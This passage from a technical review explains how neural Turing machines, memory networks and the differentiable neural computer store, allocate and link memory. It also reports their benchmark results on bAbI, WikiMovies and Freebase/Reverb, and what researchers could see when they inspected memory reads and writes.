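Here $w^w$ holds the write weights and $w^h$ the read weights of read head $h$. The part in brackets raises a slot's usage when the machine writes to it. The factor $\psi_t$ lowers usage when a read head has just read the slot and the controller opens that head's free gate, $f^h_t$. For example, a write with weight 0.8 raises an empty slot's usage to 0.8, and a second write with the same weight raises it to 0.96. If a read head then reads the slot with weight 0.9 and its free gate is fully open, usage falls to about 0.1.

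When the controller needs a new slot, the machine sorts the slots from least to most used. It gives the first slot a weight of one minus its usage and passes only the remainder on to the next, so the slot in position $j$ of the sorted list gets

$$a_j = (1 - u_j) \prod_{i<j} u_i$$

With usages of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the allocation weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.005. If a slot has a usage of 0, it gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0. If every slot has a usage of 1, all the weights are 0, and the controller has to free a slot before it can allocate one.

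The final write weights combine this allocation with a content search, $c^w_t$, which the controller uses to update something already in memory:

$$w^w_t = g^w_t\,\big[\,g^a_t\, a_t + (1 - g^a_t)\, c^w_t\,\big]$$

The allocation gate $g^a_t$ chooses between a new slot and an existing one, and the write gate $g^w_t$ controls whether the machine writes at all. These gates make it easier to change one slot without affecting others than in the 2014 design. There, the write weights always add up to one, so the machine can keep the memory unchanged only by making the erase and add vectors close to zero. In the newer machine, closing the write gate protects every slot. The machine can also write new information to an unused slot without changing its neighbours if the controller fully opens the allocation gate.

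Freeing a slot lowers its usage value but leaves its content in place until a later write erases it, much as deleting a file on many computers marks the space as available but leaves the data on the disk. An overseer therefore can't assume that a free slot is empty. Content search doesn't depend on usage, so it can still retrieve content from freed slots, which Csordás and Schmidhuber later identified as a cause of errors.

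When the machine reuses a slot, the earlier content is lost. The DeepMind team tested reuse by having a network with 10 slots copy ten short sequences, 50 vectors in all. The network freed each slot straight after reading it and wrote the next sequence into the same slots. This is efficient, but someone who opened the memory at the end of the run would find little or nothing of the earlier sequences.

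### Write order as an audit record

The differentiable neural computer also records the order in which it fills its slots. The record is a table called the temporal link matrix, $L$, in which the entry $L(i,j)$ is close to 1 if slot $i$ was the next one written after slot $j$. To keep it up to date, the machine also stores a list $p$, which shows how far each slot was the last one written:

$$p_t = \Big(1 - \sum_i w^w_t(i)\Big)\, p_{t-1} + w^w_t$$

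$$L_t(i,j) = \big(1 - w^w_t(i) - w^w_t(j)\big)\, L_{t-1}(i,j) + w^w_t(i)\, p_{t-1}(j)$$

The first term of the second formula weakens old links to and from the slots the machine is writing to, and the second term adds a link from the last slot written to the one being written. The formula applies only to pairs of different slots, since the machine doesn't link a slot to itself.

Suppose the machine writes to slots 3, 7 and 1, in that order, with all the weight of each write on a single slot. The table $L$ then has a 1 for the link from 3 to 7 and another for the link from 7 to 1. If the machine writes nothing for a few steps between two writes, its write weights are all zero, so $p$ and $L$ don't change and the order is kept. A read head can follow the links forwards by multiplying its last read weights by $L$, or backwards by multiplying them by $L$ with its rows and columns swapped. Three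 more numbers from the controller, the read modes, set the mix of following the links forwards, following them backwards and searching by content.

The link matrix resembles an audit trail, because an inspector can pick any slot and look up what the machine stored just before and just after it. In their plain-language account, Wayne and Graves describe the links as representing "the order in which information was stored". But the record has gaps even when each write goes to exactly one slot. If the machine writes to slots 3, 7 and 1 in that order and then writes to slot 7 again, it removes the links from 3 to 7 and from 7 to 1 and adds one from 1 to 7. Nothing then shows that slot 7 once came between the other two, whereas an accountant's ledger would keep the old entry and add a new line. The link matrix also doesn't store the time of a write, the input that led to it or the content that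 it replaced.

The links become unreliable when writes don't land entirely on the intended slot. If each write puts 0.9 of its weight on the intended slot and 0.1 on some other slot, the link between two consecutive writes has a strength of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Every later write that spills 0.1 onto either of the two slots cuts that strength by a tenth, so ten such writes bring it down to 0.28. The losses multiply along a chain of links. If every link has a strength of 0.81, a read head that starts on the right slot has only about 0.12 of its weight on the right slot after ten steps. Going forwards one link and then back leaves about 0.66 on the starting slot, and *Lie-Access Neural Turing Machines* notes that the design doesn't make the backward step a true inverse of the forward one.

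The full table has one entry for every pair of slots, so the DeepMind team also described a smaller version that keeps only the strongest links. It deletes any link weaker than $1/K$, where $K$ is a fixed number, and the team found that $K = 8$ was enough. In the example above, 18 such spills would take the link below one-eighth and remove it from the record. The team saw no clear loss of performance, which is reasonable evidence that the network can do without the weak links, though an auditor might still need them.

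Csordás and Schmidhuber found signs of this blurring in networks that they trained to copy sequences several times. The weights from the forward links rarely peaked near 1, and they became more blurred over time. The network hardly used the links and relied on content searches instead. When Csordás and Schmidhuber added a sharpening step to the links, the weights stayed sharp, and the network used the links in every repetition. Without that step, the link matrix would have told an inspector little about how the network chose where to read.

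Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, came closer to a proper audit log while trying to reduce the memory used in training. Training a neural Turing machine by gradient descent requires the state of its memory at every past step, so a simple implementation copies the whole memory each time. Their design reads only a few slots at once, typically four or eight, and writes only to the slots it has just read or to the one unused for longest. Because few slots change at each step, it can store the changes instead of the whole memory. Training then undoes these changes one step at a time, from last to first, to restore each earlier state.

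Rae and colleagues kept a list of specific, reversible changes to save computer memory during training. An auditor would also want such a list. Anyone running an ordinary neural Turing machine or differentiable neural computer could get an equivalent record, without using the link matrix, by saving a copy of the memory matrix after every step.

### The claim of "greater transparency"

Graves and colleagues wrote in 2014 that feedforward controllers often give a neural Turing machine "greater transparency" than recurrent ones, because the pattern of reading and writing is usually easier to interpret than the internal state of a recurrent network.

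A feedforward controller's activations don't carry over between steps, so it has to store anything it needs later in the memory matrix, where an observer can see it. It can imitate a recurrent network by reading and writing the same slot at every step, which in effect makes the hidden state visible in the matrix. A recurrent controller also has internal memory outside the matrix, which Graves and colleagues compare to the registers in a processor.

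*Neural Turing Machines* also notes that a feedforward controller with one read head can work on only one stored vector per step, and needs two heads to combine two vectors. A recurrent controller avoids this limit because it can remember what it read earlier. On a sorting task, the feedforward version needed eight heads to do its best, while the version with an LSTM controller used five. But the feedforward version learned faster on a task that involved recalling the next item in a list.

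Graves and colleagues based their claim of transparency on observation and didn't measure it. The claim is about traceability, meaning the pattern of reads and writes, and doesn't extend to what the slots contain. Csordás and Schmidhuber encountered this limit when they tried to explain why a differentiable neural computer could copy a sequence a few times but failed when it had to make more copies. They suspected that the network used a different search key for each repetition. They could inspect everything it read and wrote, but they said the idea was hard to prove because people can't easily interpret the vectors it writes or the keys it searches for.

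The DeepMind team used recurrent controllers for the differentiable neural computer's main experiments, on question answering, graphs and block puzzles. In a test of the link matrix, however, they used a feedforward controller so that the network couldn't store the sequence in the controller's state. With a recurrent controller, a complete log of the memory may therefore miss some of what the machine has stored. Some of the answer may also come directly from the controller, because the machine computes its output by adding a vector from the controller to what it has just read from memory.

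## Controlled experiments on accuracy and on adding facts without retraining

Researchers tested these designs mainly by comparing them with networks that had only a hidden state, on tasks that required remembering particular items. The networks with memory usually performed better, often by a wide margin. Fewer experiments tested whether a network could use facts added to its memory after training, which is closer to what someone updating a working system would need.

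### Simulated stories

Weston and colleagues trained the 2014 memory network on 7,000 statements and 3,000 questions from their simulated stories, and tested it on the same number of new ones. To make the task harder, they asked about objects as well as people, because locating an object requires combining sentences. They also asked about people and objects last mentioned up to five sentences earlier, whereas the easier version asked only about those in the latest sentence. A sentence needed for the answer could be up to 65 sentences back.

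The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the five versions of the task.

| Network | People, latest sentence | People, last five sentences | People and objects, last five sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 60.9 | 23.8 | 17.8 |
| LSTM | 64.8 | 35.2 | 29.0 |
| Memory network, one search | 31.0 | 21.9 | 18.5 |
| Memory network, one search, with sentence order | 60.2 | 60.8 | 44.4 |
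| Memory network, two searches, with sentence order | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |

The simulation has five rooms, so random guessing would be right about a fifth of the time. On the hardest version, neither the simple recurrent network nor the most basic memory network did better than that. The memory network scored lower than the LSTM even though its slots held every sentence of the story, so dividing the memory into slots was not enough. Without information about order, the network could pick a sentence about a room the person had since left, and with only one search it could not connect an object to the person who had carried it.

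The gap between 99.9% and 29.0% overstates the advantage of the memory, because the memory network's training data marked the sentences that supported each answer, while the LSTM had only the answers. Weston and colleagues note that recurrent networks can't easily use such labels. However, they tuned the recurrent networks separately for each version of the task and used the same settings for the memory network throughout, so careless tuning of the recurrent networks is unlikely to explain the gap.

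### The bAbI tasks

The bAbI tasks gave researchers a shared test that covered more skills. Weston, Bordes and colleagues modelled them on software tests that each check one behaviour, so that a failure would show which skill was missing. The answers are single words or short lists, and an adult who reads English could get them all right.

Three of the 20 tasks require one, two and three supporting sentences, respectively. Another depends on word order, and another on who did what to whom. The next five cover yes-or-no questions, counting, lists, negation and uncertainty, such as knowing only that John is in either the classroom or the playground. Two concern pronouns, one concerns sentences with two subjects, and one concerns time expressions such as "yesterday". The last six test deduction (Gertrude is a sheep and sheep are afraid of wolves, so Gertrude is afraid of wolves), induction (guessing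 one swan's colour from another's), relative position, relative size, finding a route, and people's motives.

A network passes a task if it answers at least 95% of the questions correctly, a threshold that Weston, Bordes and colleagues call arbitrary. The results below, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues compiled, are average error rates across the 20 tasks.

| Network | Error, 1,000 training questions per task | Tasks failed | Error, 10,000 training questions per task | Tasks failed |
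|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network with labelled supporting facts | 6.7% | 4 | 3.2% | 2 |
| End-to-end memory network | 12.4% | 11 | 4.2% | 3 |
| LSTM | 51.3% | 20 | 36.4% | 16 |

The end-to-end network and the LSTM both learned from answers alone, so comparing them is fairer than the comparison on simulated stories, and the memory still made a large difference. The labels raised accuracy by about six percentage points with the smaller training set and one point with the larger.

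The two error figures for the end-to-end network come from different versions of it. The 12.4% (12.6% in the paper's text) is for a network trained on all 20 tasks together. The 4.2% is for a larger network with an extra non-linear step, trained separately on each task. With 10,000 training questions per task, the jointly trained network had an error of 7.5%. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained each network ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error, because some runs failed badly.

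The memory network in the first row is also an improved version of the 2014 design. With 1,000 questions per task, the original averaged 75% correct and the improved version 93%. The original got only 47% on yes-or-no questions. Its scoring function adds up how well pairs of texts match, but "yes" is the right answer only if the question and the fact agree. Adding a non-linear layer to the scoring function raised its accuracy on yes-or-no questions to 100%.

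More training data helped the LSTM only on some tasks. On questions that need one supporting sentence, its error fell from 50% to zero as the number of training questions rose from 1,000 to 10,000. On questions that need two, its error went from 80.0% to 81.9%. Guessing among the six locations the simulated world typically has would give an error of about 83%, so the LSTM apparently never learned to connect two facts.

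To test whether repeated reading improved accuracy, Sukhbaatar and colleagues varied the number of hops in the same design. When the network learned all the tasks together from 1,000 questions each, its average error was 25.8% with one hop, 15.6% with two and 13.3% with three. On the questions that need two supporting sentences, the error fell from 62.0% with one hop to 15.6% with two, but only to 14.0% with three. This is what one would expect if each hop found one of the sentences.

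An average can also hide an odd failure. The network with the 4.2% average error got 51.8% of the induction questions wrong, while a smaller version trained on the same number of questions got 0.1% wrong. Both designs can evidently represent the solution, so the larger one probably failed to learn it in training.

According to *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, a single differentiable neural computer trained on all 20 tasks together, with 10,000 questions per task, had an average error of 3.8% and failed two tasks. The best earlier network trained on all the tasks together, the end-to-end network, had an error of 7.5% and failed six. The differentiable neural computer also read the stories one word at a time, without a designer putting each sentence in its own slot.

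### Copying, recall and maps

Graves and colleagues tested the neural Turing machine on tasks that contain no language. To find out whether a network could learn a procedure, they tested it on longer inputs than those it was trained on. They trained it to copy sequences of up to 20 random eight-bit vectors, then gave it sequences of up to 120.

The Neural Turing Machine copied sequences of 30 and 50 items with very few mistakes. At 120 items it wrote one vector twice, which pushed the later items one place out of position, so the error score was high even though the output looks almost right to a person. With sequences longer than its 128 memory slots, it began to overwrite earlier items. A standard LSTM copied sequences of up to 20 items almost perfectly but rapidly got worse on longer ones.

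In a harder version, the networks had to copy a sequence a given number of times and then signal the end. Both learned this for up to ten copies of up to ten items. The neural Turing machine could also handle longer sequences and more copies, but it could not keep count, and after the eleventh copy it gave the end signal after every repetition. Graves and colleagues suspected this was because they had presented the number of copies as a single value, which doesn't extend easily beyond the range seen in training.

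In the associative recall task, the networks received a list of two to six items, each made of three vectors, and then one item from the list. They had to produce the item that followed it in the list. The neural Turing machine's error was close to zero after about 30,000 training episodes, whereas the LSTM's had not reached zero after a million. With a feedforward controller, the neural Turing machine was also nearly perfect on lists of 12 items, twice the longest length in training.

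The advantage was smaller on other tasks. The neural Turing machine did slightly better than the LSTM at predicting the next bit of a sequence from the frequencies seen so far, but it never matched the best possible predictor. It did substantially better than the LSTM at sorting 20 vectors by priority and returning the top 16. Graves and colleagues called all these experiments preliminary.

The graph experiments with the differentiable neural computer are more relevant to updating a system, because the network had to answer questions about a structure it had not seen in training. The DeepMind team trained it on random graphs, presented as lists of links. Each link had a starting point, an end point and a label, like two stations and the line that joins them. The network had to work out where a given route would lead, find the shortest path between two points, or infer a relationship that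 spanned several links. The team made the graphs and the questions harder as training progressed.

On route-following questions, the easiest kind, the best LSTM from an extensive search averaged 37% accuracy on the first difficulty level after almost two million training examples. The differentiable neural computer reached 98.8% on the last level after about one million.

*Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* then reports results on two graphs that the networks received only after training. The graphs were a map of the interchange stations in central London's Underground, with 84 links, and an invented family tree, with 54. The differentiable neural computer followed seven-step routes on the Underground with 98.8% accuracy and worked out four-step family relationships, such as "maternal great uncle", with 81.8% accuracy. It found the shortest path in only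 55.3% of cases where that path had four steps.

A person could therefore have replaced the London map with one of another city by giving the network a different list of links, with no retraining. The network would have written the new links to its memory and used what it had learned about following routes. But it had to be given the facts again with each problem, so these experiments don't show whether someone could change one link in a memory that had been in use for months.

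### What artificial tasks can show

Made-up data lets researchers know exactly which facts an answer needs, vary the distance to those facts, and generate as many examples as they like. It also makes failures easy to interpret, because an LSTM that can't connect a football to the person who picked it up in a world of four people is unlikely to make similar connections in a newspaper archive. Weston, Bordes and colleagues believed that a learner that failed one of their tasks would probably fail real tasks that call for the same reasoning. They did not believe that a learner that passed them all would be close to full understanding, and they recommended testing on real data too.

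The bAbI release also includes a version of the tasks with the words scrambled so that no person can read them. A good learner should do about as well on this version as on the original, because bAbI tests how well a network picks up patterns from examples and depends little on knowledge of English or of the world.

Every bAbI test story is new to the network, so each question is in a sense a small test of whether the network can use new facts without retraining. But the names, rooms and verbs are familiar. The English tasks use about 150 words in total (Sukhbaatar and colleagues count 177 in their version of the data), and a generator with a few sentence patterns produces both the training and the test stories. Every word therefore appears many times in training, and the test stories rarely contain new phrasing. This makes it easy for the network to find the right slot, which is often the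 hardest part of using a large memory.

In *Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks*, Bordes, Usunier and colleagues (2015) filled a memory with about 12 million facts from Freebase, a collaboratively built database, and collected 108,442 questions written by human annotators. Each question needs a single fact, such as the language Jamaicans speak. This resembles the easiest bAbI task, on which memory networks make almost no errors, but here the best memory networks got only 62% to 64% of the questions right. A preliminary search had put the right fact among the candidates for about 86% of the questions, so for more than a fifth of all questions the right fact was available and the network chose another one.

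Results on ordinary text were also closer than those on artificial tasks. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained their network to predict the next word and measured its perplexity, for which lower is better. A perplexity of 111 roughly means that predicting each word is as hard as choosing among 111 equally likely words. Their best network reached 111 on a standard collection of text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, against 115 for a tuned LSTM. On a larger collection taken from Wikipedia, the figures were 147 and 154, though they trained each of their networks on it only once. An advantage of 4% or 5% is respectable but much smaller than the gap between 12.4% and 51.3% on bAbI.

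Weston and colleagues gave an informal example of the same contrast in 2014. They combined the network that answered questions about stories with a second one that used 14 million facts from the web, and kept the higher-scoring answer to each question. The combined system correctly answered that the milk was in the office, but replied "milk taste like milk" when asked what milk tastes like.

### Why tidy storage mattered

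WikiMovies, which Miller and colleagues built in 2016, tests how much a network's accuracy depends on the form in which its memory holds facts. It has more than 100,000 questions about films, which a network can answer from any of three sources that cover roughly the same information. The sources are a curated database with nine kinds of facts, such as director, actor and year; a database that software extracted from Wikipedia; and the opening section of each film's Wikipedia article. To keep the comparison fair, Miller and colleagues removed facts from the curated database if the names in them didn't appear in the articles.

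The figures below are the percentages of questions for which the network's top answer was correct.

| Network | Curated database | Wikipedia text | Extracted database |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stored facts | 54.4 | 54.4 | 54.4 |
| Plain memory network | 78.5 | 69.9 | 63.4 |
| Key-value memory network | 93.9 | 76.2 | 68.3 |

Separating keys from values improved accuracy with all three sources, most of all with the curated database. The plain and key-value networks had the same facts there, but the plain network had to use one vector both to match the question and to supply the answer.

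The knowledge source affected accuracy at least as much as the choice of network. The key-value network's accuracy fell by 17.7 points when it used Wikipedia text instead of the curated database, and by 25.6 points when it used the extracted database. Errors in the extracted database caused part of the second drop, because a network can't recover a name that the extraction missed or garbled. Only 56% of the pairs of names linked in the extracted database matched pairs in the curated one. For the film *Blade Runner*, the extraction software correctly recorded that Hampton Fancher wrote it, but also produced the entry "special police, Blade retired Blade Runner".

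Wikipedia articles, by contrast, contained most of the answers but were still harder to use than the database. To find out why, Miller and colleagues turned the database's facts into sentences and gradually made the sentences more like natural prose.

| What the memory held | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Facts from the curated database | 93.9 |
| Each fact as a sentence, one pattern per kind of fact | 82.9 |
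| Each fact as a sentence, many patterns | 80.0 |
| One pattern, with "it" often replacing the film's name | 76.0 |
| One pattern, with some facts joined into one sentence | 74.0 |
| All of these complications together | 72.5 |
| Real Wikipedia articles | 76.2 |

Putting the facts into sentences lowered accuracy by 11 points, although no information was missing and the wording followed a fixed pattern. In the database, the designer has already marked which part of the fact to match and which part to return, but a sentence like "Blade Runner came out in 1982" doesn't mark which words belong in the key and which in the value. Varying the wording lowered accuracy by only another three points.

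The other two complications interfere with how a memory is divided into slots. If a sentence reads "It was directed by Ridley Scott", its slot contains nothing to match a question about *Blade Runner* unless the designer adds the title to the key. If a sentence joins two facts, its slot matches questions about either one and gives the network more than one name to return. The version with all the complications was harder than Wikipedia itself, probably because Miller and colleagues replaced names and joined facts more often than real writers do.

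What each slot stored also mattered with the real articles. In preliminary tests, the key-value network answered 52.4% of questions correctly with a whole sentence in each slot and 66.8% with a window of a few words around each name. Adding article titles raised this to 74.1%, and marking the central word raised it to 76.9%. Most of these gains came from a person deciding in advance what the answers would look like. Such choices suit the film questions, whose answers are almost always names, years or labels.

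In the first WikiMovies table, a network with no stored facts, which learned only to associate questions with answers, got 54.4% right. Miller and colleagues made sure that no test question appeared in the training set, even in different words, but the 96,000 training questions were about the same films and people. Whatever the network learned from them had to be in its weights. The plain memory network with the extracted database did only nine points better, so we can't tell from its score alone how often it needed its memory. The key-value network with all three sources scored 92% on questions about how many votes a film had received on a film website. The possible answers were a few labels running from "unheard of" to "famous", and most are probably easy to guess.

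Miller and colleagues also tested their network on WikiQA, a smaller dataset with only about 1,000 training examples, where the network has to pick from a list the sentence that answers a question. The key-value network scored 0.707, where 1 means always ranking the correct sentences first, and the best competing method scored 0.706. The plain memory network scored 0.517, barely above the 0.510 of a weighted count of shared words. Key-value memory matched the best methods of 2016 on these real questions, but it didn't stand out as it had on the curated film facts.

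### Adding facts after training

The 2014 paper made an early attempt to use a memory network on unfamiliar material, a *Lord of the Rings* story. The network correctly answered three questions about where the ring, Bilbo and Frodo were. The story's sentences followed the patterns of the training stories and used familiar verbs such as "took" and "dropped". Three questions about one story are too few to show how reliably a network handles new names.

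A year later, Bordes and colleagues ran the experiment closest to updating a working system. They trained a memory network to answer questions from Freebase and then, without further training, added 14 million facts from Reverb, a collection that software had extracted from web pages. Freebase has a fixed list of several thousand relationships, whereas Reverb has about 600,000 because it takes them straight from the text, as in "sheep, be-afraid-of, wolf". Reverb also contains duplicates and ambiguous names, and its facts are less reliable than Freebase's.

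To add these facts, Bordes and colleagues expressed them using words and Freebase entries for which the network already had learned vectors. They matched 17% of the names in Reverb to Freebase entries, and represented the remaining names and all the relationships as the words they contained. The network could then compare a new fact with a question in the same way as an old one.

The test used 691 questions, each with a small set of candidate facts from Reverb that people had marked as correct or incorrect. The network's top choice was correct for 67% of the questions, and combining five networks raised this to 68%. Picking at random would have scored 35%. An earlier system designed for Reverb scored 54%, and the best specialised system in the comparison scored 73%.

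The result depended heavily on training with groups of questions that people had worded differently but that meant the same thing. Leaving these out, with the rest of the training unchanged, lowered the score from 67% to 52%. The Reverb questions vary more in grammar and vocabulary than the Freebase ones. The network could use facts added to its memory only as well as its weights let it interpret the question.

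The result is less impressive than it first appears. The 67% was the highest score among nine single networks trained in different ways, the lowest of which scored 52%. Bordes and colleagues also list 72% for the 2014 memory network, which had trained on Reverb. But Weston and colleagues had reported an F1 score of 0.82 on the same benchmark for a version that also counted exact word matches. The 72% is the 0.72 they reported for their version without the matches. (Scoring fewer facts to save time lowered the 0.82 to 0.80 or 0.68, depending on the method.) The loss from not retraining was therefore closer to 15 points than to the five or six that the comparison implies.

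The test also leaves out much of what updating involves. The network chose from a short list of candidates, so it didn't have to find a new fact among millions. All the changes were additions, so the test didn't cover deleting a fact or adding one that contradicted an old one. Bordes and colleagues didn't report whether adding the 14 million extra facts changed the network's answers to the Freebase questions, which someone maintaining a real system would want to know before accepting the update.

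### Remembering rare events

*Learning to Remember Rare Events* (Kaiser, Roy and colleagues, 2017) addresses a related problem, that ordinary training teaches a network little from an example it sees only once. A translation system may rarely see the name "Dostoevsky" in training and so fail to learn the German spelling, "Dostojewski". The paper introduces a key-value memory that stores such an example as soon as it appears and can be attached to many kinds of network.

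The key is a vector of activations from one of the network's layers, and the value is the correct answer, such as a category or the next word of a translation. The memory also records the age of each slot, meaning how long ago it last changed. During training, the memory handles each new example in these steps:

1. It finds the stored key most similar to the activations that the example has produced.
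2. If the value in that slot is the correct answer, it moves the key halfway towards the new activations and resets the slot's age to zero.
3. If the value is wrong, it writes the new activations and the correct answer to one of the oldest slots, replacing whatever was there.

Kaiser and colleagues' network writes an example to memory in one step, without gradient descent. Gradient descent still trains the rest of the network, with a penalty that pushes activations towards stored keys with the right answer and away from those with the wrong one. They never clear the memory during training, so the network can use an example from many thousands of steps earlier. A single matrix multiplication was fast enough to search up to half a million slots.

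"Learning to Remember Rare Events" reports the best results at the time on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters used to test learning from single examples. The paper also introduces an artificial task that requires a network to remember single examples over a long time. Networks with the added memory did well on it, while standard networks did badly. When the memory was added to a large English-to-German translation system, average quality stayed the same and the system could translate rare words such as "Dostoevsky". Showing the system related translations before the test significantly raised its score on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches one by a person.

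The translation test comes closer than the Reverb one to adding knowledge to a real product, because the system already worked well without the memory. However, the effect of a stored example is less certain, because the network combines what it retrieves with the output of its last layer, and the rest of the system can outweigh a retrieved word. The keys are also activations, so they can go stale if training continues, the problem that led Weston and colleagues to store plain text. Moving a key towards new activations refreshes it, but only when a similar example with the same answer appears.

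Kaiser and colleagues suggested that their memory "can be traced back to training examples" and might therefore help explain a model's decisions. The values are easy to read, since each is a category or a word. Tracing a slot to its examples is harder, because once several examples have updated a slot, its key is a blend of them, and the memory stores only keys, values and ages. Finding the sentence that taught the system a particular translation would require a separate log of which examples had changed each slot.

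## What researchers saw when they looked inside the memory

Accuracy scores measure how often a network was right, but not how it arrived at its answers. To find that out, the groups that built these networks recorded and plotted reads and writes on test examples, and some also tried to work out what the memory slots contained. Most of the results describe one example in detail.

### Copying, sorting and looking things up

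Graves and colleagues plotted the neural Turing machine's read and write weights while it copied a sequence of random vectors, with black for a weight of zero and white for a weight of one. As the input arrived, a single bright spot moved along the memory, one slot per step. During the output the read head passed over the same slots in the same order, and the vectors it read matched the ones the network had written. From these plots they wrote out what they believed the network was doing as a short program:

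1. Move the head to a starting slot.
2. For each input vector, write it to the current slot and move on by one.
3. When the input ends, return to the starting slot.
4. Read the current slot, output the vector, move on by one, and repeat.

*Neural Turing Machines* remarks that a human programmer would do much the same in a low-level language. In the program, the head wraps round once it runs out of slots, which also explains why the network overwrote earlier items when a sequence was longer than the memory. But the program's four steps could never write one vector twice, as the network did when copying 120 items, so the network only approximates the program.

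The match between the vectors written and the vectors read adds little evidence beyond the matching locations. A head that focuses sharply on a slot reads whatever is stored there, so if the locations match, the vectors will too, whatever code the network uses. The plots don't show how the 20 numbers in a slot represent the eight bits of an input.

When asked to copy a sequence several times, the network wrote the sequence once and read it as many times as needed, six in the plotted example. The read head also seemed to go through one extra slot to get back to the start, which Graves and colleagues compare to a "goto" statement in a program. They don't identify where the network kept count of its copies, although counting was the part of the task it got wrong beyond ten copies.

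In the sorting task, Graves and colleagues asked for the top 16 vectors to see whether the network would use a binary heap, a standard method that arranges items in a branching tree. The memory plots suggested a simpler method, in which the network used each vector's priority to choose the slot to write it to. Reading the slots in order then gives a sorted list. To check this explanation, they fitted a linear function that predicts the slot from the priority, and its predictions closely matched the slots the network had used. This is a better test than the one for copying because the guess produced specific locations that could have been wrong. They showed the match in a plot but didn't report the size of the error.

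Associative recall, in which the network had to produce the item that followed the queried one in a list, was harder to explain. In the plotted example, the read head went directly to the three slots that held the three vectors of the right answer, but the read weights did not show how it had found them.

The network also wrote a different vector to memory at each marker separating two items. Graves and colleagues found that the search key it used after the query corresponded to one of these vectors, and concluded that each vector was a compressed code for the item the network had just read. In a simplified layout, slots 1 to 3 hold item A, slot 4 holds the code for A, and slots 5 to 7 hold item B. When A comes back as the query, the controller recomputes its code, finds slot 4 by content, and shifts one place to slot 5, where B begins.

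Nobody could have found this ingenious solution from the read weights alone, without the write weights, the written vectors and the search key. Even with all of these, Graves and colleagues identified the code by its role in the search and could not interpret the numbers in it.

### A wrong prediction traced to a wrong slot

One of the inspections also revealed the cause of an error. The network's task was to read a sequence of 200 bits, predicting each bit before seeing it. The chance of a 1 depended on the previous five bits, so each of the 32 possible contexts had its own probability. These probabilities changed with every sequence, so the network had to estimate them as it read.

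The best possible predictor counts what has followed each context so far. If a context has appeared $N_1$ times before a 1 and $N_0$ times before a 0, the predictor gives the next 1 a probability of

$$\frac{N_1 + \tfrac12}{N_1 + N_0 + 1}$$

For example, if a 1 has followed a context three times out of four, the probability is 3.5/5, or 0.7.

Graves and colleagues followed two contexts, 00010 and 01111, through one test sequence. Each time a context recurred, the read head returned to the same slot, and the write head went there on the next step. The vectors added after a 1 were roughly the opposite of those added after a 0. The researchers took this as a sign of a "distributed 'counter'", a tally not stored as any single number in the slot. The writes also became fainter as a context recurred, which they thought might mean the slot held a proportion rather than two counts. That would make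 sense, because the second observation can move a running average by up to a half, but the twentieth can move it by at most a twentieth.

At two points in the sequence, the network's prediction was clearly wrong compared with the best predictor's. At one of them, the previous five bits were 01101, but in the plot the head appears to have gone to the slot for 01111, so the network made its prediction from the wrong tally.

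The standard LSTM also drifted away from the best predictions, but Graves and colleagues could only speculate that it was forgetting the start of the sequence. The external memory therefore helped with diagnosis here, but only as far as identifying the slot. The two contexts differ by a single bit, and the plots don't show what happened inside the controller to make it confuse them. Noticing the error also depended on having the best possible predictor to compare with, and few real tasks have one.

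### Hop weights and the sentences that mattered

Sukhbaatar and colleagues printed the end-to-end memory network's read weights beside the sentences of a story. The table shows their example for the question "Where is the milk?", which the network correctly answered "hallway". The last column shows which sentences the creators of the bAbI tasks had marked as necessary for the answer.

| Sentence | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Marked as necessary |
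|---|---|---|---|---|
| John dropped the milk. | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | no |
| John took the milk there. | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.00 | yes |
| Sandra went back to the bathroom. | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | no |
| John moved to the hallway. | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Mary went back to the bedroom. | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | no |

On the first hop, the network put a weight of 0.88 on the sentence about taking the milk, and by the last hop its weight was entirely on the sentence about John's move to the hallway. The dataset marks these same two sentences, but the marks weren't used in training, so the agreement is independent evidence that the network had learned to pick out relevant sentences. The 2014 memory network was trained on the marks, so the same agreement there would only have shown that the training had worked.

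The real network used more steps than a person would need. The question requires two facts, but the network had three hops, so it focused on the same sentence in the first two. In another example, "Where is John?", the first hop gave a weight of 0.37 to an outdated sentence that put him in the bedroom and 0.60 to the later one that put him in the bathroom. By the second hop, the outdated sentence had a weight of only 0.02.

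The most impressive example comes from the induction task. The network was asked for Greg's colour, which the story never gives. It attended mostly to "Greg is a frog" (0.76) on the first hop, then to "Brian is a frog" (0.98) and finally to "Brian is yellow" (1.00). The three hops read like the steps a person might take to work out the answer.

A fourth example, about sizes, is harder to interpret. The answer depends on the suitcase being bigger than the chest and the chest being bigger than the chocolate. The network gave the first of these sentences a weight of 0.88 in the second hop and the other a weight of 0.90 in the third. In the first hop, the weights of the five sentences shown add up to only 0.21, so the remaining 0.79 must have gone to slots that the example leaves out. The milk example has a much smaller gap, with first-hop weights that add up to 0.94. The printed sentences therefore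 give a tidier picture than the full set of weights would.

In all four examples, every marked sentence has the highest weight among those shown in at least one hop. Sukhbaatar and colleagues concluded that the network "successfully learns to focus on the correct supporting sentences". They didn't report how often this happened across the test questions, although the dataset marks the necessary sentences for every question and a program could have counted the matches. With the smaller training set, the network still got more than 10% of the answers wrong on average, and a count would have shown whether the weights favored the wrong sentences in those cases.

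Sukhbaatar and colleagues did report average weights over the whole test set for the version that predicted the next word of ordinary text. Some hops concentrated on the most recent words while others spread their weight over the entire memory, and the two kinds tended to alternate. They compared this to an older way of predicting text, which combines the statistics of short word sequences with a store of recently used words. An average avoids the problem of chosen examples, but it can't show why the network predicted a particular word. They also scaled each hop's weights so that the largest was 1, so a reader can't compare the strength of one hop with another.

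### Recovering facts from vectors

The differentiable neural computer's memory was harder to read because its slots hold vectors produced by the controller rather than sentences. In *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, the DeepMind team trained a logistic regression decoder to read a stored map of the London Underground. This simple classifier takes weighted sums of the numbers in a slot and converts them into probabilities for each station and line. It recovered the link stored in each slot, such as "Oxford Circus to Tottenham Court Road, Central line, east".

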